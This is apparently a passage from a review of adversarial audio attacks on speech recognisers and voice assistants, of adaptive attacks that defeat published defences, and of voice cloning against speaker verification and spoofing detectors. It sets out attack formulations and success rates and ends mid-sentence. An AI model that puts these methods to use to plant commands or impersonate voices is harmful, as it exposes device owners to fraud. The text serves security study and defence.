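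Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested more directly whether people could hear the change. They attacked Lingvo, a recogniser built entirely on neural networks. They first found a quiet perturbation that worked, then removed the loudness limit and penalised only the part of the perturbation above the masking threshold. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. Listeners wearing headphones reported noise in 19 percent of the original recordings, 23 percent of the altered ones and 66 percent of those made with Carlini and Wagner's method. Someone who heard only the altered version would therefore probably not suspect anything. When listeners heard both versions, they picked the original as more natural 66 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent.

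### Making the change survive a room

Schönherr's and Qin's teams fed these recordings to the recogniser as files. A perturbation played aloud must also work despite the room's echoes, which the attacker usually cannot predict.

Qin and colleagues dealt with this by simulating many rooms. The effect of a room can be described by its impulse response, which is roughly what a microphone would record if someone made one sharp click at the loudspeaker's position. Software can calculate the impulse response from the room's size, its echo time and the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and apply it to any recording. The attacker then looks for a perturbation that works on average across the rooms:

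minimise E[L(r(x + d), t)] subject to ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where r is the effect of a randomly chosen room and E is the average over rooms. This is called expectation over transformation. In practice, the attacker picks a new random room at each step and follows the gradient for that room. A change that helps in only one room tends to cancel out over many steps, while one that helps in most rooms accumulates.

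The researchers tested the altered recordings in 100 simulated rooms not used to build the attack. Carlini and Wagner's method never succeeded there, and neither did the researchers' own masked perturbations. Perturbations trained on many rooms succeeded 63 percent of the time, or 50 percent when the researchers also used masking. Lingvo transcribed only 31 percent of ordinary sentences perfectly in the same rooms, so it recognised the attacker's sentences from these perturbations more often than ordinary ones.

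But listeners heard noise in 83 percent of the recordings that still worked in the rooms, even with masking, compared with 6 percent of the originals. A perturbation has to be strong to work despite echoes, which makes it hard to hide. Qin and colleagues also acknowledged that their recordings worked in simulation but did not fully work over the air.

### Songs that carry commands

Music is a good place to hide a perturbation because people play it near their devices and expect it to contain many sounds at once. In *CommanderSong* (2018), Yuan and colleagues tried to hide 12 commands, including one to make a credit card payment, in 26 songs. They computed the perturbations against the Kaldi speech recogniser and tested whether the songs could spread through the internet and radio.

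The songs could fool Kaldi when played over the air, but Schönherr and colleagues point out that this depended heavily on the loudspeaker and recording device. The perturbations were also louder than those hidden by masking, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 15 decibels, compared with almost 22 in the best of Schönherr and colleagues' tests.

Some of the same researchers then turned to commercial products in *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). They had no access to the models inside Google Home, Amazon Echo or Microsoft's Cortana, but these companies also sold speech recognition as an online service. The researchers assumed that each service used a model similar to the one in the company's device. They sent each service about 1,500 recordings of synthetic speech and trained a small substitute model on the answers. The substitute was a crude copy, so they combined it with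 a larger, unrelated Kaldi model and selected examples generated with both.

They reported success with 98 percent of commands on the devices, counting a command as successful if the device carried it out at least twice in up to 30 playings. That is enough for an attacker who can play a song repeatedly, though someone may notice the failed attempts. None of the people in their listening study could identify a command after hearing a recording once.

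The attack did much worse when Wang and colleagues repeated it in 2023. All 10 recordings worked on Google's and Microsoft's online services, and 2 worked on Amazon's, but none worked over the air on any of five voice assistants. To check whether the music was too loud, the researchers mixed an ordinary spoken command into it at the same power, and the assistants recognised the command every time. The researchers suspect that processing inside the devices removed the perturbation.

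These results conflict less than they seem to. A recording that works in two of 30 playings has about a 7 percent chance of working each time. If Wang and colleagues played each recording once, ten recordings this unreliable would all fail on a given device about half the time. The failure on every device still suggests that the products had improved, but it is weak evidence that the attack no longer worked at all.

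### Attacking a recogniser through its answers

An attacker can also skip the substitute model and search by sending altered recordings directly to the recogniser under attack. This is easier if the recogniser returns probabilities, because the attacker can then see whether a change has made the target sentence slightly more likely. If it returns only a transcript, most small changes have no visible effect.

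*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) compares what earlier attacks require and introduces Occam, which needs only the recogniser's transcript. Occam breaks the search into smaller problems, each covering part of the recording, and solves them together. The figures below are for recordings sent as files. The query count for Occam comes from Wang and colleagues.

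| Attack | What the target returns | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues (2019) | Prediction scores | about 300,000 | under 40% |
| SGEA (2021) | Prediction scores | about 300,000 | 100% |
| Devil's Whisper (2020) | Confidence scores | about 1,500 | about 50% |
| Occam (2021) | Transcript only | up to 30,000 | 100% |

The attacks had different targets, so the table is only a rough comparison. Taori and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech as if they couldn't see inside it, whereas Devil's Whisper and Occam attacked commercial services. Chen and colleagues reported a much higher figure for their own attack, nearly 100 percent on most services, possibly because they counted the share of commands for which they found at least one working recording.

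Occam's perturbations were fairly loud. The average signal-to-noise ratio was 14 decibels, so the perturbation had about a fifth of the recording's amplitude. Operators' query limits also hinder attackers, and Siri has no public service for them to query.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms* therefore includes a second attack, NI-Occam, which sends no queries. The attacker uses other models to build the recording, then plays it to the device. The attack worked 52 percent of the time on average across Siri, Google Assistant, Cortana, Amazon Echo and a product from the Chinese company iFlytek. This is the best result here for planting commands in commercial assistants over the air, but the perturbation was louder still, at about a third of the recording's amplitude. Wang and colleagues did not include NI-Occam in their test of attacks on assistants.

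### Why success on one recogniser rarely carries over

An attack without queries relies on transfer, which is much weaker for speech than for images. Chen and colleagues first tried the standard method, training a substitute model on more than 5,000 answers from Google's service, but only 25 percent of the resulting examples worked on that service. They compare this with earlier attacks on commercial image classifiers, where a substitute trained with 800 queries gave a transfer rate above 90 percent.

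A targeted attack on speech is hard to carry over to another recogniser partly because it has to get a whole sequence right, while an image classifier usually outputs one label. If each character in a 20-character sentence independently had a 90 percent chance of carrying over, the whole sentence would carry over about 12 percent of the time. Real errors are not independent, and a language model can correct some of them, but longer sentences still offer more chances to fail.

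Researchers disagree about what else affects whether a recording altered to fool one recogniser also fools another. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) disputes an earlier survey, *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020), by Abdullah, Warren and colleagues. It says the survey attributes this transfer mainly to similarities in the two models' architecture, training data and settings. The later paper argues that the robustness of the perturbation matters more, and that the survey's examples may have been too closely fitted to DeepSpeech. It cites CommanderSong, whose perturbations were trained to withstand random noise and transferred from Kaldi to iFlytek's recogniser.

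The fragility of Carlini and Wagner's recordings supports this second explanation. If faint noise can stop a perturbation from working on the model it was built for, it is unlikely to work on a different model. But fragility can't be the only reason these recordings fail on other models. Wang and colleagues tested a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that was built to withstand distortion, with a perturbation about as powerful as the recording, and it failed on all three online services and all five assistants.

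### What changed with Whisper

In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a family of recognisers trained on a very large and varied collection of speech. Whisper copes well with accents, background noise and unfamiliar recordings, so it seemed it might also resist adversarial examples.

In *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022), Olivier and Raj attacked Whisper models of every size with full access to their internals. For a large majority of recordings, they could both garble the transcript and make the model output a sentence of their choice. Whisper resisted untargeted attacks no better than earlier recognisers. The multilingual models also had a new weakness. They detect the language of a recording, and a perturbation that made them misidentify it easily ruined the transcript.

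A speech recogniser that handles random noise well can still be fooled by adversarial noise. Random noise changes a recording in an arbitrary direction, and most directions have little effect on the transcript. An attacker searches for the few directions that have a large effect, and training on more varied speech does not necessarily remove them.

Whisper also made white-box attacks more realistic, because anyone can download it. An attacker who knows that a product runs an unmodified copy has the same access to the model as a researcher. The attacker doesn't always need a new perturbation for each recording. Raina and colleagues (2024) found a short sound that, when added before almost any speech, makes Whisper output nothing. Carlini and Wagner had listed the existence of such universal perturbations as an open question six years earlier.

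### Planting a sentence over the air in 2026

In *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, Protopopov (2026) combined masking and simulated rooms in an attack on Wav2Vec2, an open-source recogniser, and tested it with a real loudspeaker and a laptop microphone. The attack had to produce the target sentence in more than 700 simulated rooms. It also allowed for the limited frequency range of loudspeakers and microphones, and for uncertainty about exactly when the recogniser would start listening.

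The attack succeeded in four of ten playings with masking and failed in all ten without it. Protopopov had expected masking to make the attack less reliable, as Qin and colleagues had found. The word error rate, measured against the target sentence, was 9 percent with masking and 44 percent without. The masked version took 11.5 hours to compute, compared with 1 hour for the unmasked one, and went through many more rounds of optimisation in the simulated rooms. Those extra rounds may have helped more than the masking did.

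Without room simulation, the masked attack never worked, and its word error rate was 87 percent. Even the best version sounded noisy. Stronger masking might have hidden the noise, but the number of steps grew exponentially and Protopopov gave up after two days of computation. Ten playings on one set of equipment give little indication of how often the attack would work elsewhere. But they show that making a recogniser write down an exact sentence from a recording played over the air was still difficult in 2026, even for an attacker with full knowledge of the recogniser.

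### Garbling a transcript is easier

Attackers can do much better if they do not care what the wrong transcript says. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, developed an untargeted attack that changes the speech itself instead of adding noise to it. A neural network, the encoder E, turns the recording into features that describe its sounds at a higher level than individual samples. The attacker alters these features slightly, and a second network, the vocoder V, turns them back into audio:

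altered recording = V(E(x) + d).

The attacker alters the whole recording to make the correct transcript as unlikely as possible, while limiting the size of the change and penalising jitter and high-frequency noise. The altered recording still sounds like natural speech.

Liao and colleagues computed the changes using only the small version of Whisper, whose word error rate rose from about 5 to 75 percent. The same recordings produced error rates of 53 percent on the large version, and 42 percent on Wav2Vec2 and 40 percent on HuBERT, two recognisers designed differently from Whisper. Attacks that added noise to the waveform mostly transferred poorly to Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. According to the researchers, their changes carried over because different recognisers rely on similar high-level features of speech, and altering those features affects them all.

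When the researchers rebuilt the audio without the part of the method meant to mislead the recogniser, the word error rate was only 6.6 percent, so rebuilding alone was not enough to cause the errors. Ten volunteers transcribed the altered speech with an error rate of only 5.5 percent, and judged 86 percent of the altered recordings indistinguishable from the originals.

The attack also worked when the recordings were played aloud. The researchers played 100 sentences from three speakers through a loudspeaker and recorded them with smartphones. The recogniser's word error rate was 7.45 percent on the original recordings and 78.23 percent on the altered ones. The test was small and used only one indoor setting, but the difference is far too large to be explained by the loudspeaker or the room.

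The word error rate of 78 percent measures mistakes in the transcript, not the attacker's control over what it says. The attack could make a recorded call impossible to search or stop an assistant from understanding its owner, but it could make the assistant unlock a door only by a very unlikely accident.

Wang and colleagues describe two attacks that try to plant a command by playing a short burst of sound over the owner's real request. AdvPulse can make a recogniser transcribe a short command, but it may also pick up the owner's remaining words, which would spoil the command. SpecPatch can also mute the words that follow. Both attacks were designed with full access to the recogniser, and SpecPatch failed every time Wang and colleagues tried it on commercial services and assistants.

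SMACK, which changes the rhythm and intonation of speech instead of adding noise, did better in the same tests. It worked in 4 of 10 attempts on Google Home and 3 of 10 on Siri, but never on Amazon Echo or Bixby. It can only produce transcripts that sound similar to the original words, so a person nearby would hear something close to the command. One recording of "typhoon is coming" came out as "an iPhone is coming", and Bixby then corrected the transcript because it made no sense.

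## Which defences against altered recordings survive an attacker who knows them?

A defence that stops existing attacks may fail against attackers who know about it. For example, adding random noise stopped Carlini and Wagner's first altered recordings from working, but not the ones they later made with louder alterations to withstand the noise.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, tested a simple adaptive attack, one designed around a known defence. The defence rounds every audio sample to the nearest multiple of 256, on a scale from about −32,768 to 32,768, which removes much of a quiet perturbation. Rounding also hinders a gradient attack, because a tiny change to a sample usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes would help. They then built perturbations out of multiples of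 256, which rounding leaves intact. These fooled Mozilla's DeepSpeech recogniser on all 50 recordings from one collection, but they were much louder, at 9 decibels below the recording instead of 36.

A better attack can get past rounding without the extra loudness. Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021), in *WaveGuard*, applied the real rounding when checking the output but ignored it when calculating the gradient. A small change can then push a sample over a rounding boundary. They got past an even coarser rounding with perturbations about 37 decibels below the recording. Yang and colleagues' attack was also adaptive, but it made rounding look stronger than it was.

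In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined 13 published defences, 12 of them for images. Most of the designers had run their own adaptive attacks, but Tramèr and colleagues got around all 13 defences, usually with simpler attacks. One image classifier kept an accuracy of 48 percent under its designers' attack. Tramèr and colleagues cut that to 26 percent with larger steps, 10 percent with more steps, and zero with repeated runs of a second method. A good score under an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, unless the attacker tried hard to break it.

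### Transcribing the recording twice

WaveGuard, a defence by Hussain and colleagues, transcribes a recording and a processed copy of it, then counts how many characters differ between the two transcripts. Processing rarely changes the transcript of ordinary speech but often destroys a sentence planted by an attacker, so a large difference suggests an attack.

The researchers tried five kinds of processing. The three simple ones were rounding, filtering, and lowering the sampling rate and then restoring it. The other two rebuild the audio from a compressed description. One uses a Mel spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has in frequency bands spaced roughly as people hear them. The other uses linear predictive coding, which describes speech as a source of sound passing through a filter that resembles the vocal tract.

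To defeat WaveGuard, the attacker needs both transcripts to match the target sentence t, and so solves

minimise L(x + d, t) + L(g(x + d), t) subject to max|d| ≤ ε,

where L is the loss used to plant a sentence and ε limits the largest change to any sample. Hussain and colleagues ran this attack on DeepSpeech with 100 recordings and a limit of 500. The table compares it with Carlini and Wagner's original attack. An accuracy of 50 percent is no better than a coin toss.

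| Processing | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy, adaptive attack | Average peak of adaptive perturbation | Processing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | 98.5% | 50% | 215 | 0.001 s |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 50% | 92 | 0.035 s |
| Lower sampling rate | 100% | 50% | 342 | 0.148 s |
| Mel spectrogram | 100% | 95.5% | 500 | 0.569 s |
| Linear predictive coding | 100% | 86% | 500 | 0.781 s |

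Filtering gave almost no protection against an attacker who knew about it, since fooling DeepSpeech without any defence took a perturbation with a peak of 81. The two speech-based methods were much harder to defeat because a perturbation has to change something that the compressed description keeps. They failed only when the researchers raised the limit on the peak to 4,000. The average peak was then 2,461 for the Mel spectrogram and 2,167 for linear predictive coding, more than 25 times the undefended figure.

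Perturbations this large, 15 to 17 decibels below the recording, are clearly audible. They would reveal an attack hidden in quiet speech, but an attacker who hides a command in loud music may accept the noise. The perturbations in CommanderSong and Occam were about as strong, as far as the different measures can be compared.

WaveGuard doesn't change the original transcript, so its drawbacks in ordinary use are false alarms and delay. DeepSpeech took 2.5 seconds per recording on the processor used for the timings. If the original and processed recordings are transcribed in parallel, only the processing time adds to the delay. The detector caught nearly all of the original targeted attacks and flagged no ordinary recordings. But the test included only about 100 ordinary recordings, so the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3 percent. At that rate, someone who gives 20 commands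 a day would get about four false alarms a week.

### Comparing part of a recording with the whole

Yang and colleagues proposed a check that needs no audio processing beyond cutting the recording. It transcribes the first part separately and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The two nearly match for ordinary speech. One full transcript began "then good bye said the rats", and the first half on its own gave "then good bye said the raps". An altered recording that was transcribed as "hey google" gave only "he is" for its first half. The perturbation works on the recording as a whole, so cutting the recording tends to disrupt the sentence the attacker planted.

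The check scored about 0.93 on two collections of speech, where the score is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered recording as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing would score 0.5. The check also flagged every CommanderSong recording the researchers tried. It requires a second, partial transcription of each recording, and it does not suit one-word commands, which have too little speech to divide.

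Yang and colleagues then attacked their own detector. They first altered the two parts of a recording separately and joined them, which failed. They had more success altering the recording so that both the whole and its first half produced the intended text. This lowered the detector's score to 0.61 when the detector also cut the recording at the halfway point. But when the detector chose the cut at random, the score stayed between about 0.79 and 0.89, and they concluded that this version was robust.

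Tramèr and colleagues doubted this because the attack had no limit on loudness. An attacker who can add unlimited noise should always succeed, if only by drowning out the original speech, so a low success rate pointed to a fault in the attack. They wrote a similar attack that worked on cuts at 25, 50 and 75 percent of the recording at once. For each cut, they tried to make the partial transcript match the opening of the target sentence. Trying to match whatever the recogniser currently produced would have made the two goals conflict.

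The attack produced the target sentence and fooled the detector every time, even when the cut was random. The median peak perturbation was 46, compared with 41 for DeepSpeech with no detector, so the check adds almost no protection against an attacker who knows about it.

### Cleaning the recording or retraining the model

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before recognition. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model for this. A diffusion model is a network trained to turn noise into realistic sound in small steps. AudioPure first adds a little random noise to the recording to mask the perturbation. The diffusion model then removes the noise, ideally leaving only the speech.

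Adversarial training changes the recogniser itself. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it to give the correct answer y on the altered recordings. The aim is to find the model f that minimises the average of

max L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

Wu and colleagues compared both methods on recordings of spoken digits. Their adaptive attack followed the gradient through all of AudioPure for up to 100 steps. They checked that averaging over AudioPure's random noise did not help the attacker. The table gives the share of digits the model still identified correctly. The maximum-norm attack limits the change to any one sample, the Euclidean attack limits the total change, and the query attack uses only the model's answers.

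| Defence | No attack | Maximum-norm attack | Euclidean attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

Adversarial training did worse on the Euclidean attack because the researchers had trained the model on maximum-norm perturbations. AudioPure wasn't specialised to one type of perturbation, since it wasn't trained on attacks. Adversarial training did better on the query attack, which is more realistic for a commercial product.

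The perturbations in this test were small, at most 0.002 on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1. At 0.016, close to the limit of 500 in the main WaveGuard test, AudioPure's accuracy fell to 53 percent under a shorter attack. Adding more noise and doing more cleaning raised it to 69 percent, but reduced accuracy against the small perturbations because it also erased some of the speech. On a second dataset of four keywords, AudioPure lowered accuracy on unaltered recordings from 100 to 91 percent, and its accuracy under attack was 61 percent.

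These results are promising but narrow. A digit classifier chooses among only ten answers, which makes it far easier to protect than a system that transcribes whole sentences, and the attacks came from the same team that built the defence. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that the diffusion model requires extra time and computation. Speed remains a concern in later work on speaker verification. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), a purifier called DAP produces better-sounding audio than methods that add noise first, but it takes longer and needs many adversarial recordings for training.

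Adversarial training adds no delay once the model is in use, but the developer has to run an attack throughout training. This is much harder for a full speech recogniser, because strong attacks on sentences take far longer to compute. Olivier and Raj (2021), in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*, note that an earlier attempt used a one-step attack instead, which gives weaker protection.

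Newer attacks also get around adversarial training by altering recordings in ways the model hasn't trained on. Liao and colleagues used the "small" version of Whisper to build recordings that change the speech itself instead of adding noise. They then tested the recordings on the smallest and largest versions, which they had protected with adversarial training or input processing. The recordings transferred to these versions better than those of any other attack they compared.

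*Whisper Smarter, not Harder* (Shen, 2025) suggests that a low-pass filter may be an effective defence for Whisper against sounds that suppress part of a transcript. The results for filters on DeepSpeech and on spoken digits are a reason for caution. An attacker who knows the filter's cutoff frequency can try to put the perturbation below it.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing can offer a mathematical guarantee, rather than just evidence that past attacks failed. The defender makes many copies of the recording, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and takes the most common answer. A small perturbation hardly changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can hardly change how often the classifier gives each answer.

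No perturbation with a Euclidean norm below R can change the answer, where

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each sample, p_A is the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning answer, and p_B is the probability that it gets the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, because a normally distributed quantity has a 90 percent chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its average.

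Suppose σ is 0.02, and 90 percent of noisy copies are classified as "yes" and 10 percent as "no". Then

R = 0.01 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.026.

R limits the total norm of the perturbation over the whole recording. A one-second clip with 16,000 samples receives noise with a total norm of about 0.02 × √16,000 ≈ 2.5, so the guarantee covers perturbations about one-hundredth as strong as the defender's noise. Raising p_A to 0.99 and lowering p_B to 0.01 would less than double R.

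A useful guarantee therefore needs a lot of noise, which reduces accuracy. Wu and colleagues combined smoothing with AudioPure on the spoken digits, using 100,000 noise samples to estimate the probabilities. At the lower of their two noise levels, they could certify the correct answer for only 45 percent of digits even with no perturbation, and for 35 percent with perturbations of norm up to 0.5.

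Taking a majority vote is also difficult for whole sentences, because the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with length. Olivier and Raj found that 100 noisy copies of one recording typically produced 100 different transcripts, so there was usually no most common transcript to choose. Their method instead lines up the transcripts of 16 noisy copies and picks the most common word at each position.

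Olivier and Raj tested this defence on DeepSpeech2, which had a word error rate of 9.7 percent on ordinary speech. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 raised the rate to 63 percent. Voting combined with training on noisy speech lowered it to 12 percent, while voting combined with noise reduction, without retraining, lowered it to 26 percent. The recogniser can process the 16 copies together, which limits the delay, but the voting time grows faster than the number of copies, and Olivier and Raj considered more than 50 copies impractical.

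The adaptive attack averaged the gradient over 16 noisy copies. It could still produce the attacker's chosen sentences in the transcript, with a few errors, but the signal-to-noise ratio fell from 27 to 8 decibels for the retrained model. This means the perturbation's amplitude rose from about 4 to 40 percent of the recording's, which anyone would hear.

Smoothing worked less well against attacks that only garble the transcript than against those that plant a chosen sentence. At 25 decibels, which the researchers say is typically hard to hear, a garbling attack raised the smoothed recogniser's word error rate to 60 percent. The undefended recogniser reached 100 percent, so smoothing helped, but a user would still get a useless transcript. The researchers' claim that the defence withstands all inaudible attacks is fair only for planting a sentence.

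Olivier and Raj also proved a guarantee for sentences, based on whether a transcript's word error rate is below some limit k. If this holds for a noisy copy of the recording with probability p, and p is above one half, then it remains more likely than not under any perturbation smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). Checking this would take tens of thousands of runs per sentence, too many for them to do in a reasonable time. Even if a faster recogniser made it feasible, the guarantee would cover only the number of wrong words, not the meaning.

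### Limiting what a voice can do

None of these defences would help much against ultrasonic commands or cloned voices. Both contain the words the attacker wants, so there is no planted sentence to disrupt. Defending against ultrasonic commands calls for a different microphone. Liveness detection covers more cases by looking for signs that a loudspeaker, not a person, produced the sound. Wang and colleagues describe it as widely adopted but judge that current defences do not fully stop advanced attacks.

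An assistant can instead limit what spoken requests can do, however the sound was made. Li and colleagues list bank transfers, purchases, stolen credentials and fake messages asking friends for money among the plausible harms. Most everyday requests, such as setting a timer, carry no such risk, so a designer can add a check only to those that could cause serious harm.

Asking for spoken confirmation is the weakest check, because an attacker who can hide a command in a recording can usually hide a "yes" as well. The assistant's question may alert the owner, but only if the owner is at home and the volume is up.

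A spoken PIN is a better defence if the device limits guesses. Alexa allowed three attempts in Sugawara and colleagues' 2020 tests, which gives an attacker a 0.03 percent chance of guessing a random four-digit code. But a spoken PIN is easy to overhear, and an attacker can replay it.

Requiring the owner to unlock the phone is a much stronger defence, because no sound can enter a passcode or supply a fingerprint. In the same tests, Siri and the Alexa app already required this for some requests. A smart speaker could send the request to the owner's phone for approval. With this second factor, meaning separate evidence that the owner agrees, an attacker would need control of the phone as well as the speaker.

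The evidence for these rules is limited, because Sugawara and colleagues tested whether the rules stopped an attacker but not how often owners found them annoying or turned them off. The rules probably burden people with visual or physical impairments most, and Hussain and colleagues mention these people as users who benefit from speech interfaces. For someone who cannot easily pick up a phone, an unlock rule may remove the reason for having a voice assistant.

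To interrupt the owner less often, a voice assistant could ask for approval on the phone only when a detector such as WaveGuard flags a risky request. If the detector raised a false alarm, the owner could tap to approve the command instead of having it refused. But an attacker who could fool the detector would avoid the extra check, so requiring approval every time is safer for unlocking a door or sending money.

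## Can a cloned voice pass as the owner of the device?

An attacker often doesn't need a clone, because many assistants carry out commands in any voice. Fortune (2017) reported that a television presenter in San Diego repeated "Alexa ordered me a dollhouse" on air. According to the station, some viewers' Amazon Echo speakers processed this as a command and placed orders. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* lists a voice on the radio or television as a possible cause of a false wake.

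### A speaker that obeyed itself

Esposito, Sgandurra and Bella (2022) showed in *Alexa versus Alexa* that an Echo also obeyed commands it played through its own loudspeaker. They used ordinary synthetic voices that imitated nobody. An attacker briefly in the house could pair a phone with the Echo over Bluetooth in about 25 seconds, without a PIN, and play the commands later from outside. A remote attacker could trick the owner into opening a malicious skill (an Alexa app) that played a radio station the attacker controlled.

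The Echo lowered its playback volume when it detected the wake word, so long commands often failed. None of the voices could get it to dial a phone number. The researchers then found a software flaw that kept the volume up, and used it to turn off lights in 14 of 15 attempts, place phone calls in 11 of 15, change a calendar in 8 of 9 and buy something on Amazon in all 5. They also tried songs with hidden commands, made with the Devil's Whisper method, but at most 2 percent of these samples made the Echo carry out a full command. Plain synthetic speech was far more reliable, but everyone in the same room could hear it, so the attack is best suited to an empty house.

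Amazon rated the flaws as medium severity. In March 2022 it told Threatpost that it had fixed a problem that let skills wake the device remotely using long silences, and that it monitored skills for malicious behaviour. Amazon did not mention commands played over Bluetooth in that statement, so it is unclear whether it closed that route.

Alexa could already learn its users' voices, but Esposito and colleagues point out that Amazon did not use this ability to restrict actions. They suggest speaker verification as one remedy, if its developers train it to reject synthetic and replayed speech.

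### How a voice becomes a score

A speaker verification system uses a neural network, the speaker encoder, to turn a recording into a vector, which is a list of numbers of fixed length. Developers train the encoder so that recordings of one person give vectors that point in similar directions, whatever the person says. The system stores a vector e at enrolment and computes a vector v for each later recording. The similarity that it compares with its threshold is the cosine of the angle between the two:

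similarity = (e · v) / (‖e‖ ‖v‖).

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way.

Suppose a system gives these scores, which are invented for illustration:

- The owner's recordings score 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.77 and 0.68.
- Other people's recordings score 0.71, 0.63, 0.52, 0.44 and 0.31.
- Clones of the owner's voice score 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.74 and 0.65.

| Threshold | Owner rejected | Other people accepted | Clones accepted |
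|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 0.70 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.80 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.70, the system wrongly rejects the owner and wrongly accepts other people at the same rate, 20 percent, which is its equal error rate. That rate doesn't include clones, and four of the five clones pass at this threshold. A threshold high enough to stop every clone, such as 0.90, would also reject the owner four times out of five.

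Cloned voices score highly because cloning software is built to reproduce much the same characteristics that the verifier measures. In SV2TTS, a published text-to-speech system, a speaker encoder computes a vector from a few seconds of the victim's speech. A second network uses that vector to set the voice as it turns the attacker's text into a description of the sound over time, and a third turns the description into audio. The attacker's encoder and the verifier's may come from different developers, but both have learned to keep what identifies a speaker and discard the words. Voice conversion instead starts with someone else's speech, keeps the words, and replaces that speaker's vocal characteristics with the victim's.

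### Clones against commercial systems

In *Hello, It's Me*, Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues (2021) tested public voice-cloning software on four speaker verification systems. They first repeated a 2015 attack that used an older kind of speech synthesis. The attack still fooled a verifier from the same era more than 90 percent of the time, but newer verifiers accepted at most 11 percent of the samples. Those newer verifiers accepted far more of the samples made with SV2TTS, a more recent cloning system.

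| System | What the researchers counted | Result with SV2TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblyzer (open source) | Samples accepted, two collections of speech | 50% and 100% |
| Microsoft Azure | Samples accepted, same collections | 30% and 22% |
| WeChat login | People with at least one successful clone | 9 of 14 |
| Amazon Alexa | Commands that got the owner's response | 62% |

Resemblyzer was trained with the same loss function as SV2TTS's encoder, which probably contributed to the perfect score against it. Azure, a fairer test, rejected most individual samples, but it accepted at least one of ten for 62.5 percent of the target speakers, so an attacker with unlimited attempts would often succeed.

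For WeChat and Alexa, 14 volunteers enrolled their own voices and then played clones of themselves from a loudspeaker about 15 centimetres from the phone. The clones opened private email and calendars through Alexa. However, in limited tests, a different person's voice sometimes got through as well, so some of Alexa's 62 percent reflects a lax check rather than the quality of the clones.

The attacker needed clean recordings. When the researchers added noise to the victim's speech before cloning it, Resemblyzer and Azure rejected every clone. Some people were much easier to impersonate than others. In one dataset, Azure accepted 47 percent of the cloned samples of women's voices and 8 percent of men's. It accepted clones of native English speakers twice as often as clones of non-native speakers, possibly because most of the data used to train the cloning software came from British and American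 speakers. Wenger and colleagues consider their results a conservative estimate of the threat because companies already had better cloning systems internally.

An online survey also tested whether 200 Americans could tell a cloned voice from a real recording. When the voice was unfamiliar, they correctly answered that the two came from different speakers half of the time. When it was Donald Trump's or Michelle Obama's, they did so 80 percent of the time.

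In a second experiment, 14 computer science students spoke to two interviewers on video calls with the cameras off. One interviewer used only cloned speech. All 14 students answered this interviewer's questions, opened a website when asked and gave their student number. The researchers had told ten of them that the interviewer was ill, which explained the odd sound. The other four said afterwards that something had seemed wrong, but none had mentioned it during the call. One said it would have been insulting to do so. People listen much more critically when they know they may hear a clone, so surveys probably overstate how well listeners would do on a real call.

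### Adding a spoofing detector

None of the systems that Wenger and colleagues attacked is known to have had a spoofing detector, a classifier that judges whether speech came from a person or a machine. Some detectors use extra sensors to look for signs of a living speaker, but most commercial ones examine only the sound, which makes them easier to add to existing software.

Kassis and Hengartner (2023), in *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication*, attacked a strict voice check of the kind a bank might use. The caller has to repeat a random phrase, which rules out replaying an old recording. The caller gets in only if a verifier recognises the voice, a detector classifies it as human, and a speech recogniser finds the right words.

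The researchers suspected that detectors rely on a few superficial differences between human and synthetic speech. Pauses in synthetic speech, for example, can lack the faint sounds of a real person and microphone. The researchers altered the cloned speech to remove such differences, mainly in the pauses, the balance of frequencies and the background noise. The method required no queries to the target and no knowledge of its internals, and took about four seconds per attempt.

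Researchers chose 474 good-quality clones of 48 people's voices from an existing dataset and tried them on 14 detectors. Each detector accepted between 2 and 4 percent of the unaltered clones and between 12 and 66 percent of the altered ones. The strongest detector, based on a speech model called wav2vec 2.0, accepted 11.6 percent after the alterations, up from 1.9. Over a phone line, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 6 percent. Phone transmission discards high frequencies, which removes part of what the attacker changed. Even so, most of the other detectors the researchers tried by phone accepted more than a fifth of the altered clones.

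A caller usually gets several attempts. If p is the chance of passing all three checks once, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

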